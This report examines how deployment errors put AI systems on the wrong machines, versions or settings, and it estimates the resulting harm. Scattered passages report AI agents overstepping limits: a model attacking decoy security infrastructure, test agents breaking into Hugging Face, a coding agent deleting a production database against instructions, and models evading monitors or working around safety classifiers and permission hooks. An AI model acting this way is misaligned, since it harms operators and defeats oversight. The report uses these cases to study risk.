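# AI systems loaded onto the wrong machines by deployment errors: causes, dangers and safeguards

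## How an AI system ends up on the wrong machine

An AI system is misplaced when it runs on a machine, in a version, or with settings or connections that nobody approved. Companies constantly install new versions of AI systems on their machines, mostly automatically, and ordinary mistakes can misplace them. An inventory may be out of date, a name may point to the wrong file, or an engineer may reuse a configuration from another project. The release software then follows the inventory, name or configuration as written, often without an error message, because no part of the software has failed.

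This report covers only accidents. An AI system can also end up on an unapproved machine because a thief copies it there or because it copies itself, but defences against those cases have to allow for someone or something working to defeat them. An error such as an out-of-date inventory doesn't adapt to evade checks, so fairly simple checks can do a lot of good.

### What a deployed AI system consists of

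Training ends with a file. Murphy and Underwood (2025), in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an essay on running machine-learning systems reliably, describe a trained model in just those terms: a file that other software uses to answer requests. The file holds the model weights, the learned numbers that produce the model's behaviour once suitable software runs them. It need not be enormous. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, give the example of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, which at two bytes each comes to about 3.6 gigabytes. The weights normally travel in a checkpoint, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, describe as the weights together with the configuration and tokenizer files that a server needs in order to use them. (A tokenizer turns text into the numbers a model works on.)

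A checkpoint needs serving software, such as the open-source program vLLM, to load the weights, receive requests and return answers. It also needs settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Most systems add standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the software gives the model along with the user's input. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, also has tools, such as a command line, a browser or a robot's motors. All of this needs a host machine, which has its own layers of software. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026), an account by an engineer who runs releases of such software, lists firmware for the AI chips and for the management controllers, network-card software, drivers, runtimes and diagnostics, each with its own version and schedule.

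Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when the weights are copied to a new machine. Other safeguards, such as input and output filters, permission limits and monitors, are usually separate software or configuration, so copying only the weights leaves them behind.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the definitions muddled. They propose that a model is the trained parameters and their architecture, while a system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts. System prompts and databases that the system consults therefore fall outside the model. An adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters that engineers attach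 to a finished model, counts as part of the model. Filters are harder to classify, since some of them also contain trained parameters. Under these definitions, two machines can hold identical weights and still run different AI systems.

### From stored file to first answer

A release goes through roughly seven steps, though companies divide and name them differently.

Engineers first decide which weights, serving software, settings, instructions and filters belong together, and package them into a build. In a careful organisation they also write a release manifest, which records the exact version of every part and the machines the build may run on.

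The package then goes into a registry, a central store from which machines fetch what they run. Modular's *InferenceOps and management*, a handbook from a vendor of serving software, recommends a central view of which models are deployed, where, and by whom. The registry also gives each package a name, which may be an alias such as "latest" that people can move from one version to another, or a digest, a short code computed from the package's contents that changes if the contents change.

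The next step is to select the targets, the machines a release is meant for. An engineer writes a rule, such as "every machine of class B in the northern region", rather than listing thousands of machines by name, and the release tool applies the rule to an inventory. Software also produces the inventory, and that software has bugs. Vashishtha describes a management program, not an AI model, that collected inventory data from each accelerator card (a board carrying an AI chip) into a fixed-size buffer and never cleared the buffer between cards. A new version made each card's data about three times larger. The change passed its component tests, but the buffer overflowed on the biggest machines.

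Kubernetes, widely used open-source software that places programs on machines and keeps them running, chooses a machine before copying the program to it. An example log in Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* shows this order for a small web tool. The scheduler assigns the tool to a machine. The machine pulls the package, which takes a little over five minutes, then creates and starts a container (a closed-off environment for the program). Kubernetes handles a packaged AI model in the same order.

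Loading turns the copied file into a working model. Kim and colleagues divide this process into six stages for vLLM. The software starts a process, sets up its engine and the graphics processor, copies the weights into the processor's memory, compiles the model into faster code, runs it once on dummy input to see how much memory it needs, and records sequences of operations for quick replay. On a server that had never run them before, six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters took 57 to 85 seconds to complete all the stages. Copying the weights took only 5–11% of that time.

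Kabakibo and colleagues explain that vLLM probes the hardware at start-up and picks the software that matches it. This establishes that the machine can run the model, but nothing in the six stages establishes that anybody approved the machine. Compatibility is also a weak filter, because vLLM supports many kinds of AI chip, with more than a dozen reported in active use in 2024. A model can therefore start normally on the wrong machine. Some machines can supply attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of what the machine is and what it has started, but someone has to configure the system to require it.

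Once a model is running, the system has to route requests to it. Large installations do this with a gateway in front of their machines. The gateway in Google Cloud's *Serve an LLM with GKE Inference Gateway*, for example, spreads the load and routes requests according to the model they specify. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, lists incorrect routing between model versions as a common failure, along with misconfigured pilot groups (the few machines that receive a release first). This is an opinion article and gives no figures, so it is evidence that these faults occur but not of how often.

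The last step is activation, when the system starts to take real work. A chatbot begins receiving live requests, and an agent also gets working tools and the credentials to use them. Kubernetes can hold back traffic from a program until a readiness check succeeds, but it counts the check as passed if nobody has defined one. When the check is a web request, success depends only on the status code that comes back, so the wrong model can pass as easily as the right one.

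The later steps also happen repeatedly. *InstantInfer* (2026) lists four situations in which a model must load afresh: a user asks for a model that is not running, a burst of requests calls for more copies, developers change the weights or configuration, or a crash forces a restart. So an error in a name or setting can go unnoticed for weeks, then take effect during a restart at night, when no one is releasing anything.

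### Four mismatches

The right model can end up on the wrong machine when the deployment system selects targets using an incorrect inventory record or a rule that matches too many machines. Suppose a warehouse has short and long robotic forklifts, and the inventory lists a few of the long ones as short. Those forklifts also receive the model for short forklifts, and it computes turns for a body half a metre shorter than the one it is steering.

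A deployment error can also put the wrong version of a system on the right machine. The fault is typically in the registry, which matches a name to a particular file, although a routing error between two versions looks the same to a user. Suppose a bank's server requests the version named "latest" whenever it restarts. If a developer uploads an experimental version on Tuesday evening and the server crashes overnight, customers will be talking to the experimental version on Wednesday.

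A model's name can refer to different systems at different times, even when nothing has gone wrong. Murphy and Underwood note that the system called "GPT-4o" at 16:18 may differ from the one at 18:16, because the provider may have shipped newly trained weights, changed the system prompt or added safety controls. They would define a model's version to include the training data, any later modifications, the resulting model, and the filters and system prompt around it. Under this definition, a system with an outdated prompt is also the wrong version. For preventing accidents, it is more useful to treat wrong weights and wrong prompts as separate errors, because a check that detects the wrong weights file will miss a wrong prompt.

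In the remaining kind of mismatch, the model and machine are both right but the settings or safeguards are wrong. This can happen at loading, when the serving software reads its configuration, or later, if somebody changes the code that passes instructions to a model already in service. A well-known case in July 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions, which altered how Grok dealt with users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, and Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated conspiracy theories during that time. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic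 posts controversy* quotes xAI as saying that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If the company's account of its own failure is accurate, an inspection of the weights during those 16 hours would have found nothing wrong.

Every component of an AI system can also be correct while the system is connected to others it should not reach. This error occurs at activation, when the system receives its network access and credentials. Suppose a hotel chain tries out a booking agent on a test machine, using the approved version and instructions, but one configuration field contains the address of the live reservations database. When the agent practises cancellations, it cancels real guests' bookings.

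One mistake can cause several of these at once. For example, a model loaded onto the wrong machine often gets that machine's network access too.

### Present, running, able to act

"The model is on that machine" can mean three quite different things, and they call for different degrees of alarm.

In the mildest case, the weights are on the wrong machine's disk but no program has loaded them. Going by the start-up times that Kim and colleagues measured, starting the model would take only about a minute. Searching for stray files is not enough, because a machine can run a model without having a copy on its disk. In their prototype, one server publishes a model's weights and start-up data to a shared pool of memory, and another server, with no checkpoint of its own, starts the model from the pool in 11 to 21 seconds. They tested this on two servers with an emulated pool, so it is some way from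 common practice. In a data centre that worked this way, the wrong machine could be running a model before anyone had finished searching for the file.

A running system has its weights in the processor's memory and can answer requests. Routing and the readiness check determine whether it receives any. Deleting the weights file from the disk does not stop the system once it is running.

The power to act is separate, and it comes from the system around the model. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a game-playing program in which the model produces a probability for each possible move and the surrounding software makes the move. Without that software, the probabilities have no effect on the game. The same weights might be connected to a text box for one tester, or to a command line with an administrator's password. The line between producing output and acting is not always sharp, though.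 Grok could act without a robot arm because the system around it could publish what the model wrote.

### An invented fleet

Some questions about misplaced systems involve arithmetic, and a fixed example helps with those. In this invented example, a company has 2,000 machines in several hardware classes, and its inventory lists 20 of them, or 1%, under the wrong class. The 1% is a round figure, not an estimate of how often real inventories are wrong.

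Nobody at the company knows which 20 machines these are. When an engineer sends out a release for class B, it goes to every machine that the inventory lists as class B, including any of the 20 wrongly labelled B, and misses any of the 20 that are class B but labelled as something else. Over time, each mislabelled machine therefore receives releases meant for other hardware and misses those meant for its own. The progress report still shows complete success, because it counts machines from the same inventory. On some of the mislabelled machines that receive the release, the model will run out of memory or fail to find a chip it can use. These failures are preferable because they produce an error that someone can read. On the other machines, the model loads, passes its readiness check and begins to answer.

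## Estimating how much harm a misplaced AI system could do

Some of the mislabelled machines in the invented fleet are now answering requests with a model that nobody approved for them. How much that matters depends on the model and the machine. If the model suggests the next word in an email, somebody gets worse suggestions. If it runs an agent that can issue refunds, the company loses money for as long as the agent keeps going. Checks take engineers' time and delay releases, so a company needs at least a rough estimate of the possible harm before deciding how much to protect a release.

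### What the harm depends on

A model's abilities limit how much damage it can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, "Critical" in computer security. This means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. But plenty of damage needs no such skill, since almost any agent can delete a folder.

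The machine determines what the system can access. In *The model may not be your biggest risk*, Lorica (2026) argues that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a stronger one with tightly restricted access. The argument is hard to dispute, though it is commentary and not a measured result. A coding agent on a blank test laptop can ruin the laptop, while the same agent on the server that builds a company's software could change what every customer installs.

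Missing safeguards matter even when no user has bad intentions. OpenAI gave its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment, with decoys planted to test whether it would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests. OpenAI had told Sol to develop exploits, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but nobody had told it to attack the decoys.

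The last factor is how long the system runs before somebody stops it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that pages people who can shut down a workload. This monitoring shortens a run only if the misplaced copy is connected to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to Lorica, nobody appears to have noticed for days.

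### A rough formula

These factors go into an estimate of the harm to expect in a year:

*expected harm = releases a year × chance of a wrong target × chance that nothing blocks the start × harm per hour × hours until stopped*

The first three terms give the number of events per year, where an event is a release starting on a machine it should not be on. The harm per hour depends on the system's abilities, which safeguards are missing and what the system can access.

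Suppose a company makes 1,000 releases a year and sends 1 in 1,000 to the wrong machine, or about one a year. If checks and hardware limits stop the system from starting in 95% of those cases, the company should expect a system to start on the wrong machine 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years. The chance of this happening at least once in ten years is about 40%.

Suppose the release is a refunds agent, and on the wrong machine it wrongly pays out 20 refunds an hour, each for $50. The company loses $1,000 an hour. If an operator stops the agent after 15 minutes, the loss is $250. If the release goes out on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Sunday evening, the loss is $48,000. At 0.05 events a year, the expected annual loss is $12.50 with the quick stop and $2,400 with the slow one. An alarm that costs $500 a year and reliably brings a quick stop would therefore pay for itself,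 but a $10,000 approval process would not.

Good values for the formula are hard to find, especially for the chance of a wrong target. A company that has made 1,000 releases without noticing a wrong target can't conclude that the chance is zero. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, the company would still have about a 5% chance of making that many releases without a wrong target. Its record therefore rules out only rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, and only if the company would have noticed the mistakes.

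Multiplying the terms also assumes that the check at the start is independent of the error it should catch. If the check looks up the machine's class in the same faulty inventory that misdirected the release, it will approve the start every time, and the estimate rises from 0.05 events to 1. Errors can also repeat, as in the invented fleet. If 100 of the year's 1,000 releases were for class B, one bad record could misdirect all 100.

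Harm can also happen all at once instead of building up hour by hour. TechTarget's *4 AI incidents that harmed resilience efforts* describes a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent deleted a production database at the software company PocketOS, despite instructions to the contrary. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, apparently writing about the same case for a small AI news site, says the deletion took nine seconds and included the backups. This agent had not been misplaced, but a misplaced agent with the same access could do the same thing, and stopping it within 15 minutes would be far too late. For such agents, the estimate also needs a term for damage done at the start, which the company adds to the hourly harm before multiplying by the number of events.

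The table gives the expected loss per year for the refunds agent and for two variations on it. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Events a year | Stopped after 15 minutes | Stopped after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds agent, 95% of wrong starts blocked | 0.05 | $12.50 | $2,400 |
| Same agent, but the start check uses the faulty inventory | 1 | $250 | $48,000 |
| Same agent as in the first row, but it also destroys $500,000 of data at once | 0.05 | about $25,000 | $27,400 |

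In the last row, a faster alarm reduces the expected loss by less than a tenth. The company would do better to spend its money on blocking the system from starting, or on keeping database credentials off the machine.

A company with a low expected loss per year could still suffer a single loss that it would not survive. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour after a faulty release of ordinary trading software. A firm at risk of such a loss should consider the worst single event as well as the average.

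### Models too big to load

Some of the 95% in the example may do the company no harm, because many models are too big for most machines. A model normally needs all its weights in memory to run, and the space they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 552 billion parameters, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, its weights need about 552 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can compress them to 4 bits each, reducing this to 276 GB. An ordinary PC has perhaps 16 or 32 GB of memory, so the model will fail to load.

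The model also needs memory to cache the text it has already processed, but this adds little. DeepSeek reports 890 bytes per token (a word or part of a word), so the cache for the longest input the model accepts, 1 million tokens, takes up about 0.9 GB.

Special software can partly get round the limit by leaving most of the weights on the disk and fetching them as needed. V4.1-Flash uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token, though which ones can change from token to token. At 4 bits each, those parameters come to 8 GB, which even a fast drive takes around a second to read. A chatbot would be nearly useless at around a second per token, but an unattended agent could still write more than 100,000 tokens in two days, enough for a great many commands. Such a setup is unlikely to arise by accident, because somebody would have to configure the software that way.

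The limit does not constrain small models. The 1.8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier needs only 0.9 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it will fit on an ordinary laptop and many phones. Companies build models of this size to run on people's own devices, and a release may go to a very large number of them.

The memory limit also doesn't stop a model from being loaded onto the wrong server of the same class. A server with eight AI chips of 80 GB each has 640 GB of memory, enough for V4.1-Flash at 8 bits. A company that runs the model probably has many such servers, some for experiments and some for customers, and the model will load on any of them. The receptionist's PC is protected because it has too little memory, but a deployment error is more likely to put the model on another server in the intended data centre.

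Many agents run on the user's machine only as a light program that sends requests to a model in a distant data centre and carries out the commands that come back. Such a program will start on almost any machine, and similarly light software does end up on the wrong ones. In 2024, for example, a small package for Microsoft's Copilot assistant appeared on Windows Server machines. The model behind the program can also change without any change to the user's machine. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for its larger model, V4-Pro, to V4.1-Flash. That replacement was planned, but a routing error at the provider would reach users in the same way. For these agents, the estimate should start from what the local program has permission to do, because the program's size is no guide to the model behind it.

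### The same weights with different safeguards

A model can also load on the right machine, from the right file, and still be more dangerous than the system the company approved if its safeguards are looser. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use. Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

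Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request, and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A second AI model then examines each flagged exchange and blocks or allows it, taking the probe's result into account. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic found that this makes Fable perform nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

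The same weights do far more without those safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and several other defences, so a success falls well short of breaking into an up-to-date browser. Anthropic places the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, although it says the model is getting closer to the upper one.

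If a server meant for Fable started without the probe and the second model, the public would get something close to Mythos, and an engineer who checked the digest of the weights file would still find a match. The opposite mistake would do much less harm. A vetted security team that got Fable by accident would find Opus 4.8 answering some of its requests and would probably complain.

The public version of OpenAI's Astra can review code for security flaws and patch them, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that demonstrates an attack). A small group of testers gets fuller access first, followed by approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI contrasts results from Daybreak Blue access with results from the "default production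 configuration", which suggests that the two differ at least partly in their settings. If so, one wrong entry in a list of approved customers could give an unapproved user the restricted abilities.

There appears to be no public report of a mix-up between Fable and Mythos, or between the public and restricted forms of Astra, but a company might correct such a mistake without announcing it.

A system's weights sometimes matter more than its settings. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often different systems comply with advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them with its external guardrails in place and 2.0% when OpenAI removed them, because the refusals came mostly from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained further for security work, complied with 95.0%. On this test, loading the wrong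 weights would have increased compliance far more than losing the guardrails. Estimating the harm from a release therefore requires knowing which of its restrictions are in the weights and which are in the software around them.

### How serious the danger is

Accidental misplacement can seem minor compared with theft and misuse. OpenAI's account of how Astra could cause severe harm lists misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but does not list misplacement separately. A thief picks the most dangerous model available and keeps the copy, whereas an accident gives an arbitrary model to whoever is using the machine, and the company can usually switch it off. If the public got Mythos in place of Fable for 15 minutes, someone with bad intentions would have to be online, notice the difference and finish something harmful in that time. People who want a restricted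 model tend to go looking for it. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, describes a group on the chat service Discord that worked out the address of a restricted Anthropic model from the company's naming habits and a contractor's access. Where a company publishes its model's weights, as DeepSeek did with V4.1-Flash, a stray copy gives strangers nothing they couldn't already download.

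That argument is good for chatbots, which mostly need a malicious user before they do serious harm, but it's weaker for agents. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. If OpenAI is right, different settings would have kept the test from becoming a real intrusion, and a deployment error can also change settings.

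Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents during security tests that the Israeli company Irregular oversaw. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames a mistake in setting up the isolation around the tests and says the models did not subvert the safeguards. On his account, these were misplaced systems in the sense used here, because they had connections that nobody had approved, and some hacked real websites. He also says the fix was straightforward and took less than a day, which supports the view that ordinary care is enough. However, he has an obvious interest in that view and has disclosed few technical details. The incidents also occurred during hacking tests, so they are weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary tasks, such as booking hotel rooms.

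It's unclear whether newer models make this better or worse. Astra never went for the decoys in the test where Sol did so 56% of the time, although OpenAI warns that a lack of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to, which could lengthen the time a misplaced copy runs before somebody stops it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (software that checks whether an agent may take an action) in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, while trying to finish the user's task. But bad deployments can break these hooks, and at a million completions a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 cases a day. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low",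 up from "very low", citing its uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Misplacement is probably a minor danger for most releases, because the model has modest abilities or the machine gives it little to damage. There is much more reason to worry about an agent that has both advanced hacking skills and live credentials, or one whose main safeguards sit outside its weights. Misplacements of such agents may be very rare, but a single one could do great harm, and no company has published good figures on how often they happen or how much harm they cause.

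Records of wrong starts, including those that a check blocked, would help to settle the matter. The less worried side would have a stronger case if large operators published these records and nearly all the wrong starts had ended in error messages or poor answers, while the serious losses came from theft and misuse. Evidence for the more worried side would include a case in which an agent reached a machine by mistake and did serious damage there without anyone asking it to, or a rise from one generation of models to the next in how often agents exceed their instructions when a safeguard is missing. Researchers could test for such a rise without waiting for an accident, by giving agents everyday office tasks on a simulated wrong machine with the filters removed.

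## Controlling model versions, from naming to retirement

An estimate of harm applies only to the version of the system it was made for. If a company made its estimate for version 7 of a refunds agent and one of its servers is running version 5, the estimate doesn't apply to that server. Engineers name each version, record what it contains, and later retire it. They may also override it in an emergency or bring it back after retirement. A mistake at any of these steps can leave a machine running something nobody meant it to run.

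### Aliases and digests

A machine can request a model from a registry by alias or by digest. This table compares the two for an invented refunds agent, with the digest shortened.

| | Alias | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine asks for | `refunds-agent:latest` | `refunds-agent@sha256:4be1…a97c` |
| What it gets | Whatever version the name points to today | The one package with that digest, or an error |
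| How to move to a new version | Somebody repoints the name once | Somebody changes the digest in every configuration that uses it |
| Typical failure | The version changes and nobody notices | A machine stays on an old version after a security fix |

A program computes a digest by running the whole file through a fixed mathematical procedure. A common procedure, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, which engineers write as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest. There are 2^256 possible digests, or about 10^77, so two different files will practically never share one by accident. After copying a model, a machine can recompute the digest and reject the copy if the result differs from the digest it requested.

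Checking a model file only once, when it arrives, misses anything that changes the file afterward. It's tempting to skip later checks of a big model because checking a 552-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a second takes more than four and a half minutes.

A matching digest also doesn't mean that anyone approved the file. If an engineer pastes the digest of an experimental version into the live configuration, every machine will fetch that version and the digest check will pass. The mistake is easy to make because digests are unreadable, and a reviewer can easily miss that one string of 64 characters should have been another.

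A sensible compromise is to let people use aliases and have the release tool convert them to digests for machines. When an engineer asks to release "latest", the tool looks up which package that is, shows its readable version name for approval, and writes its digest into the configuration. A server that restarts after a crash then fetches the same package as before, even if somebody has since repointed "latest".

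### Writing a release manifest

A digest of the weights covers only the weights. A release manifest lists everything else that has to match. A short one for the refunds agent might look like this:

```yaml
release: refunds-agent-7
approved_by: [first engineer, second engineer]
weights: sha256:4be1…a97c
tokenizer: sha256:07d2…51ee
serving_software: sha256:c3f8…2b40
instructions: sha256:e916…8d03
settings:
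  temperature: 0.2
  max_output_tokens: 2000
safeguards:
  input_filter: sha256:51ab…f7c6
  refund_limit_usd: 100
tools: [read_order, issue_refund]
permitted_hardware: class B
permitted_network: production
roll_back_to: refunds-agent-6b
```

The tokenizer has its own line because a model is trained on one particular numbering of words and word-pieces. A completely different tokenizer makes the model produce nonsense, which somebody notices at once. A tokenizer that differs in only a few entries is worse, because most requests will work and a few will go wrong for no visible reason.

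The release tool can also compute a digest of the manifest. Changing one comma in the instructions changes their digest, which changes the manifest and therefore the manifest's digest. Engineers can then compare two servers by comparing one short digest from each, provided each server computes it from what it is running. A server that just repeats the digest it received with the release will appear correct whatever it is running.

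Manifests usually fail because they leave something out. If the manifest above omitted the refund limit, someone could raise the limit to $10,000 and every digest would still match. An alias in the manifest causes a similar problem, since `input_filter: latest` lets the filter change while the manifest stays the same.

Instructions need particular care because software often assembles them from several pieces just before the model reads them. The template file can match its digest even if another program later adds a paragraph to the instructions. A safer check computes the digest from the assembled text, after removing parts that are supposed to vary, such as the date or the customer's name.

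### When the provider moves the name

A company that rents a model through a provider's API (the interface its programs use to send requests) can't fill in the line for the weights, because it never has the file. It only sends the model's name and gets an answer back. DeepSeek's releases in 2026 show how much can change under the same name, even when the provider announces every change.

On 13 August, DeepSeek (2026) released the finished version of V4-Pro with the note "Model names remain unchanged". Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities* reports that a version called DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 replaced the preview edition in the API documentation. A customer could therefore send the same request before and after the release and reach two different models. Most customers presumably welcomed this, since the new version was better at agent tasks, but those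 who had tested an agent on the preview were now running it on a model they hadn't tested.

DeepSeek made a bigger change on 10 September, when it retired V4-Flash and an experimental vision model (DeepSeek, 2026). To keep customers' programs running, it temporarily sent requests that used either old name to the new V4.1-Flash.

DeepSeek also planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, but the plan never took effect. According to *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, DeepSeek announced the rerouting on 9 September, postponed it the next day to noon Beijing time on 14 September, and said on 11 September that it would keep serving V4-Pro because users wanted it. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor writing in October, quotes DeepSeek's API documentation as confirming that V4-Pro stays. The launch notice still contains the abandoned plan, so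 someone who read only the notice would be misled about which model was answering.

If the plan had gone ahead, customers who missed the announcement might have noticed the switch to V4.1-Flash from their bills. IT之家 lists the peak output price as 27 yuan per million tokens for V4-Pro and 8 yuan for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek had promised to charge the lower rate, so the cost of output would have fallen by about 70%. Customers could not detect a rerouting error this way if both models had the same price.

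DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro on benchmarks, but a model with higher scores can still be wrong for a particular job. According to The Next Web, DeepSeek's technical report describes agents in training that occasionally exploited newly published vulnerabilities or wiped important system files in their test environments. The finished model may not do these things, and the older models may have done them too, but a customer running a command-line agent has good reason to repeat its tests before accepting V4.1-Flash as a substitute.

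In October the model behind the name changed again. Exame's *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas* (2026) reports that an update called V4.1-Flash-1017 reached API customers without their changing how they called the model. The update was supposed to make answers shorter. Most people would like that, but it could break a program that looks for a figure in the third paragraph.

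Customers have a few defences. They can use a dated name where the provider offers one and ask how long it will stay fixed. They can also log the version returned with each answer, if the provider supplies it, and rerun a fixed set of tests after every announcement. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of V4.1-Flash, so a customer with enough hardware can download them, record the digest and stop depending on the name. Most customers don't have the several hundred gigabytes of AI-chip memory this requires, so their manifests will have to list a name and a date instead of a digest.

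### Changing the model without a release

Companies also change models deliberately, sometimes in a hurry. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has a runbook (instructions for engineers on duty) called *AI Gateway*. The gateway it covers routes each AI feature, such as chat or code generation, to an outside model. These choices are in a configuration file inside the released software, so changing one normally takes a code change and a full release, about 30 to 60 minutes in all. That is a long time for a feature to be down if a model's supplier has an outage.

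The runbook describes a faster method. An engineer opens the protected store where GitLab keeps passwords and similar values, enters the features to change and the models they should use, then reruns the deployment job for the version already in service. The gateway restarts, reads the new entry and uses it instead of the choice in the file. This takes 2 to 5 minutes. GitLab tells engineers to log a production change request for the record, but nobody has to review a code change first.

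Whether to skip review to end an outage sooner depends on how much damage the wrong model could do. Suppose an outage costs a company $6,000 an hour, a full release takes 45 minutes and an override takes 4. The override saves 41 minutes, or $4,100. Suppose also that one hurried change in 50 picks a wrong model that a reviewer would have caught, and that each such mistake costs $50,000. Skipping review then has an expected cost of $1,000, so the override is worth it. If the feature is an agent that could do $1 million of damage with the wrong model, the expected cost is $20,000, and the company should accept the longer outage.

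A company can avoid most of this trade-off by reviewing the alternatives in advance. In one of GitLab's examples, the chat feature has three approved options, all Claude Sonnet 4.6 but from different providers. If one provider goes down, the engineer removes it and leaves the others, so nobody has to judge a new model during an emergency. The providers may still apply different filters or default settings to the same model, so the review has to cover those too.

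Overrides cause more trouble when they stay in place after the emergency. While the entry remains, it takes precedence over the file. If a colleague releases a new default model for chat a month later, chat will keep using the old one, and anyone who reads the file will think it has switched. The gateway also picks up an entry only when somebody deploys, so an engineer could enter the wrong model on Monday, see nothing happen and forget about it, and a colleague's unrelated deployment on Thursday would put it into service.

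At the end of GitLab's procedure, the engineer turns off the fast deployment setting and removes the added entries, keeping any older overrides that should stay. This clean-up depends on somebody remembering to do it. An expiry date on each override would help, though expiry should probably raise an alarm instead of switching the model back automatically, since the original provider may still be down.

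### Knight Capital

The best-known case of a missed server involved trading software with no AI model in it. The main record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock trading.

Knight's order router took in customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a flag on an order could still switch it on. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

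In 2012 Knight wrote new router code to take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. Knight reused the old Power Peg flag to switch on the new code. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, which would have made the reuse harmless. From 27 July, it installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure at Knight required such a check.

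The exchange's programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems emailed staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so the server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

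Knight installed the code in stages, which left several days to look for the fault, but the orders that used the flag apparently began only with the exchange's programme. The staged installation therefore couldn't show what the flag would do on the eighth server, and all eight servers received flagged orders for the first time on the same morning. Knight could have sent the first flagged orders to one server at a time. The same precaution makes sense for an AI system with a new setting that stays unused until a launch date.

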